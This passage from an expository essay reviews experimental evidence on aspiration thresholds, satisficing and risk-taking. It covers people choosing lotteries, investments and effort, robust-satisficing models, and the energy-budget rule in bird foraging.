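Diecidue and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with both prospect theory and people having different thresholds. Suppose 100 people have thresholds spread evenly between −$50 and $50. Raising an outcome from −$1 to $1 crosses only about two of those thresholds. Each person's utility jumps at their own threshold, but the group's average utility rises smoothly, much as the chance of covering a bill of unknown size rises with the money available. An experiment that looks for a jump at zero in the group's results could therefore find none, even though every member's utility has a jump.

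A threshold may also move with recent events. According to *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people who had just lost money usually became less willing to gamble, but more willing if the gamble could win the loss back. If someone has just lost $30 and wants to break even, her threshold for the next gamble is a gain of $30 rather than zero.

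In *Aspirational utility and investment behavior*, Aristidou, Giga and colleagues (2025) set the threshold themselves, so they did not have to guess it. They told university students that a charity of the student's choice would receive a donation if the student's winnings exceeded a stated amount. The students then chose among lotteries with equal means and variances but differently shaped distributions. A nearby threshold increased demand for lotteries with a high chance of a small gain, and a distant but reachable one increased demand for lotteries with a small chance of a large gain.

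Two gambles with a mean of zero and the same variance show why. The first has a 90% chance of winning $1 and a 10% chance of losing $9. The second has a 10% chance of winning $9 and a 90% chance of losing $1. If the donation requires at least $1, the first gamble secures it 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If it requires $5, only the second can secure it, and its chance is still 10%.

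The students' responses varied widely, perhaps because some cared more than others about the donation. The experiment is good evidence that people pursue a threshold when something they value depends on reaching it, but weaker evidence that they have thresholds otherwise.

### Asking people to state their thresholds

Di Cagno and colleagues had 302 students divide an endowment between a bond and a risky asset that paid only in a good market. The division determined the student's chance of receiving €14 instead of €4 in a good market and in a bad one. Each student faced 18 such tasks twice. About half of them first stated their thresholds, meaning the chance of €14 that would satisfy them in each kind of market.

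If the investment met a student's stated threshold, she received €14 with the probability she had stated, even if the investment could have provided a higher one. If the investment fell short, she had no chance of €14 in that market. Her best policy was therefore to state the highest probability the investment could provide.

In the 15 tasks where the bond paid something, choices met both thresholds about 80% of the time:

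| | Odds known, first time | Odds known, second time | Odds unknown, first time | Odds unknown, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,065 | 1,065 |
| Met both thresholds | 77% | 81% | 80% | 83% |
| Good-market threshold could have been higher | 1,087 | 1,084 | 988 | 941 |
| Bad-market threshold could have been higher | 871 | 922 | 855 | 894 |

Nearly all the failures came from the bad-market threshold. The good-market threshold could have been higher in 88% to 97% of choices, and the students who set it too low reduced their chance of getting €14 in a good market by about 30 percentage points.

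The students had some reason to leave a margin, because the screen showed the chances as columns without numbers, and a student who overestimated a column's height could lose her whole chance of €14. But the margin was widest when the good-market column was full, so no threshold could exceed it. In those cases, students who knew the odds asked for about 32 points less than they could have had. Di Cagno and colleagues suggest that a fairly high chance satisfied them, which is close to what Simon had in mind, though here it cost them money.

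Experience raised the share of choices that met both thresholds by only three or four percentage points. It did more to help students avoid wasteful investments, at least among those who did not have to state thresholds. In one task with an endowment of 2, investing 0.22 in the risky asset gave a 100% chance of €14 in a good market and a 60% chance in a bad one. Investing 0.5 was wasteful because it lowered the chance in a bad market to 51% without improving the chance in a good one. Among students who knew the odds and only had to invest, the share of choices that avoided such waste rose from 32% to 45% with experience. Among those who also stated thresholds, it rose only from 16% to 18%. Thinking about thresholds may have distracted them, although they also had more to decide and a harsher payment scheme.

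Knowing the odds did not help students meet their thresholds. Students who knew the odds also matched the good-market threshold exactly in fewer of their choices (22 of 2,250) than students who did not (156 of 2,130). This is weak evidence about whether people use probabilities in general, because Di Cagno and colleagues designed the tasks so that the best investment did not depend on the odds.

### Working harder or taking a chance

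Outside the laboratory, people can often reach a threshold through effort as well as luck. A student can study the whole syllabus, or learn a few topics well and hope they come up in the exam. Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 1,092 people in Britain in *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking*. Participants chose how many tables of digits to count the zeros in, for 10p a table. In most rounds they could swap the 10p for a gamble that paid 20p a table half the time and 5p, 2.5p or nothing otherwise. In some rounds they also received a £3 bonus if their earnings reached £2, £4, £8 or £10.

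At 10p a table, a participant needs to do 80 tables to earn £8. If she gambles on her pay rate, 40 tables are enough half the time. Suppose she is willing to do only 40, and the gamble pays either 20p a table or nothing. Without a bonus, the certain rate gives £4 and the gamble averages the same. With a £3 bonus for earning at least £8, the gamble averages £5.50 and the certain rate still gives £4. But if she needs to earn only £2 to get the bonus, the certain rate gives £7 and the gamble averages £5.50. A high threshold therefore makes the gamble more attractive, and a low one can make it less attractive.

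The main analysis, which the researchers had registered in advance, covered the 201 people who chose to do between 40 and 80 tables when there was no bonus or gamble. For them, £2 and £4 were low thresholds and £8 and £10 were high ones. These were the average effects compared with having no threshold:

| | Tables chosen | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 5.0 fewer | no detectable change (p = 0.83) |
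| High threshold | 3.6 more | up 8.6 percentage points |

The increase was from roughly 36% of choices to 45%. The paper's abstract also reports that more moderate thresholds reduce risk-taking, but the evidence for this is weaker. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found less gambling among people who made sure of reaching the threshold, and more among those who needed luck to reach it. But they sorted people by the choices those people made, so everyone in the second group had gambled by definition. When they sorted people by how much work each had chosen to do without a threshold, those already above the threshold gambled about as often as before or slightly less.

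The same threshold can therefore affect people differently. A £4 target is hard for someone who would otherwise do ten tables but easy for someone who would do 80. But the results do not show that either person is satisficing. The £3 bonus creates a jump in pay, so someone who maximizes her expected earnings minus the burden of effort would respond to it too.

### Searching and choosing with unknown odds

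To test Simon's stopping rule, researchers need a record of what people examine, because the final choice alone doesn't show whether they stopped at a threshold. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, who asked participants to indicate their preferred option at every moment of a search. Participants moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above a certain level. They often missed the best option on the list, but generally chose the best of those they had examined.

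Used-car dealers set prices much as Simon's house seller does. Artinger and Gigerenzer found in 2016 that virtually all the dealers they studied started with a high price, kept it for a fixed time and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A dealer may therefore ask different prices for two nearly identical cars because one has been on the lot longer.

Ben-Haim argues that robust satisficing explains a well-known puzzle about unknown odds. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose the first urn when drawing a black ball wins $1,000, and most still choose it when the winning color is white. No single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices, because if it has fewer than 51 black balls, it must have more than 49 white ones.

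Suppose a person guesses that the second urn is half black, wants an expected prize of at least $400, and allows for proportional errors twice as large in the unknown urn as in the known one. On the scale of errors for the known urn, a bet on that urn can withstand an error of 22% if black wins and 18% if white wins. A bet on the unknown urn can withstand only 10% in either case, so she chooses the known urn both times. This fits the observed choices, but only because she is assumed to allow for larger errors in the unknown urn. To show that people reason this way, an experiment would have to measure separately how large an error they allow for in each urn.

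### The energy-budget rule

A small bird in winter has a natural threshold, which is the amount it must eat by dusk to survive the night. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens derived a rule that such a bird should choose a steady food supply if it expects to get enough, and a variable one if it expects to fall short.

Suppose the bird needs 100 seeds by dusk and has time for ten more visits to a feeder. One feeder always gives three seeds. The other gives six seeds or none, with equal chances, so both average 30 seeds over ten visits.

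| Seeds eaten so far | Chance of surviving with the steady feeder | Chance of surviving with the variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 100% | 62% |
| 65 | 0% | 38% |

With 75 seeds, the bird is sure to finish with 105 at the steady feeder, whereas at the variable one it needs at least five lucky visits out of ten to survive. With 65 seeds, the steady feeder would leave it five short, but six lucky visits to the variable feeder would be enough. The bird in this model therefore chooses the steady feeder in the first case and the variable one in the second. Like the bold gambler at roulette, it takes the best chance available, even when that chance is poor.

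Early experiments supported the rule. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, gave dark-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds, a choice between a constant reward and a variable one with the same mean. He varied how long the birds had gone without food and how quickly they could feed. Birds that were gaining more energy than they needed preferred the constant reward. According to *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions of foraging rufous hummingbirds*, birds that were breaking even had no preference, and birds that were falling short preferred the variable reward. In a 1990 experiment, Caraco and colleagues varied the temperature instead. Yellow-eyed juncos preferred the variable reward in the cold, when they needed more energy, and the constant one when it was warmer.

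The important evidence for a threshold is that birds switch to the variable food supply when they are hungry. The diminishing benefit of each extra seed cannot explain this switch, although it can explain a preference for the constant supply, because it makes a bird risk-averse even without a threshold. Stewart Calculus, a textbook, gives this explanation for juncos, which preferred the constant supply in 26 of 34 trials.

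Later evidence was much less favorable. In 1996 the biologists Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed the published experiments and found weak support for the rule. Negative results tended to come from larger species, which partly defends the theory, because a large animal is less likely to starve overnight. By 1997, no experiment had found the predicted switch when the delay before food varied instead of the amount.

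When Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the evidence again in 2013, most studies had failed to find the switch, and the share of failures had grown over time. The true share may be even higher, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Some failures may be due to how the experiments were run, since researchers kept animals short of food for very different lengths of time and an animal's earlier experience can affect its choices. Still, a rule that works only for some small birds under particular conditions does not explain how animals choose in general.

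Ben-Haim and the ecologist Yohay Carmel proposed a different model of foraging, based on robust satisficing. Suppose a squirrel expects to find 100 units of food if it stays, or 120 if it moves, minus 15 for the journey. If it maximizes expected energy, it will move, for a net 105 units. But if it needs 60 units, staying gives it enough even if the food is 40% below its estimate, while moving does so only if the food is no more than 37.5% below. It should therefore stay. If it needs 90, the margins are 10% for staying and 12.5% for moving, so it should move. An animal that stays longer than would maximize its expected energy may thus be protecting itself against errors in its estimates, though it may also have found that travel takes more energy than the biologist assumed.

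### What people do and what they should do

None of these experiments can settle which rule a person ought to follow, because how people choose can differ greatly from how they should. In Zeisberger's experiment, investors began with 20 Swiss francs and had 25 rounds in which to invest. Putting everything into the lottery that rarely lost would have left them with 22.0 francs on average. Putting everything into the lottery that usually lost would have left them with 29.9 francs on average, and over 25 rounds it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any final sum. An investor with a target for her final wealth therefore had good reason to prefer the lottery that usually lost, but people invested less in it.

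Participants may have applied a threshold of zero to each round when only the total mattered. Many had also misjudged the totals. A week later, the median guess was 24.5 francs for the lottery that rarely lost and 23.0 francs for the one that usually lost. Someone who needed the money at the end of every round would have had a better reason to avoid frequent losses.

Failing to follow a rule does not refute it either. A bird with 65 seeds that goes to the steady feeder will starve, whatever most birds do, so the rule is still good advice for anyone in that position who wants only to survive. Similarly, the person with the $900 bill can defend choosing B because of what she owes, without showing that other people choose the same way.

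When the odds are unknown and nobody can calculate the best choice, Artinger and colleagues recommend comparing a rule's results with those of other rules in the same setting. They see a promising sign in the used-car market, where dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors wait less before cutting a price. Buyers are likely to come along sooner there, so a car that hasn't sold quickly is probably too expensive. This suggests that dealers have adapted their rule to local conditions, but showing that the rule is good would also require comparing their profits with what other pricing rules would have earned.
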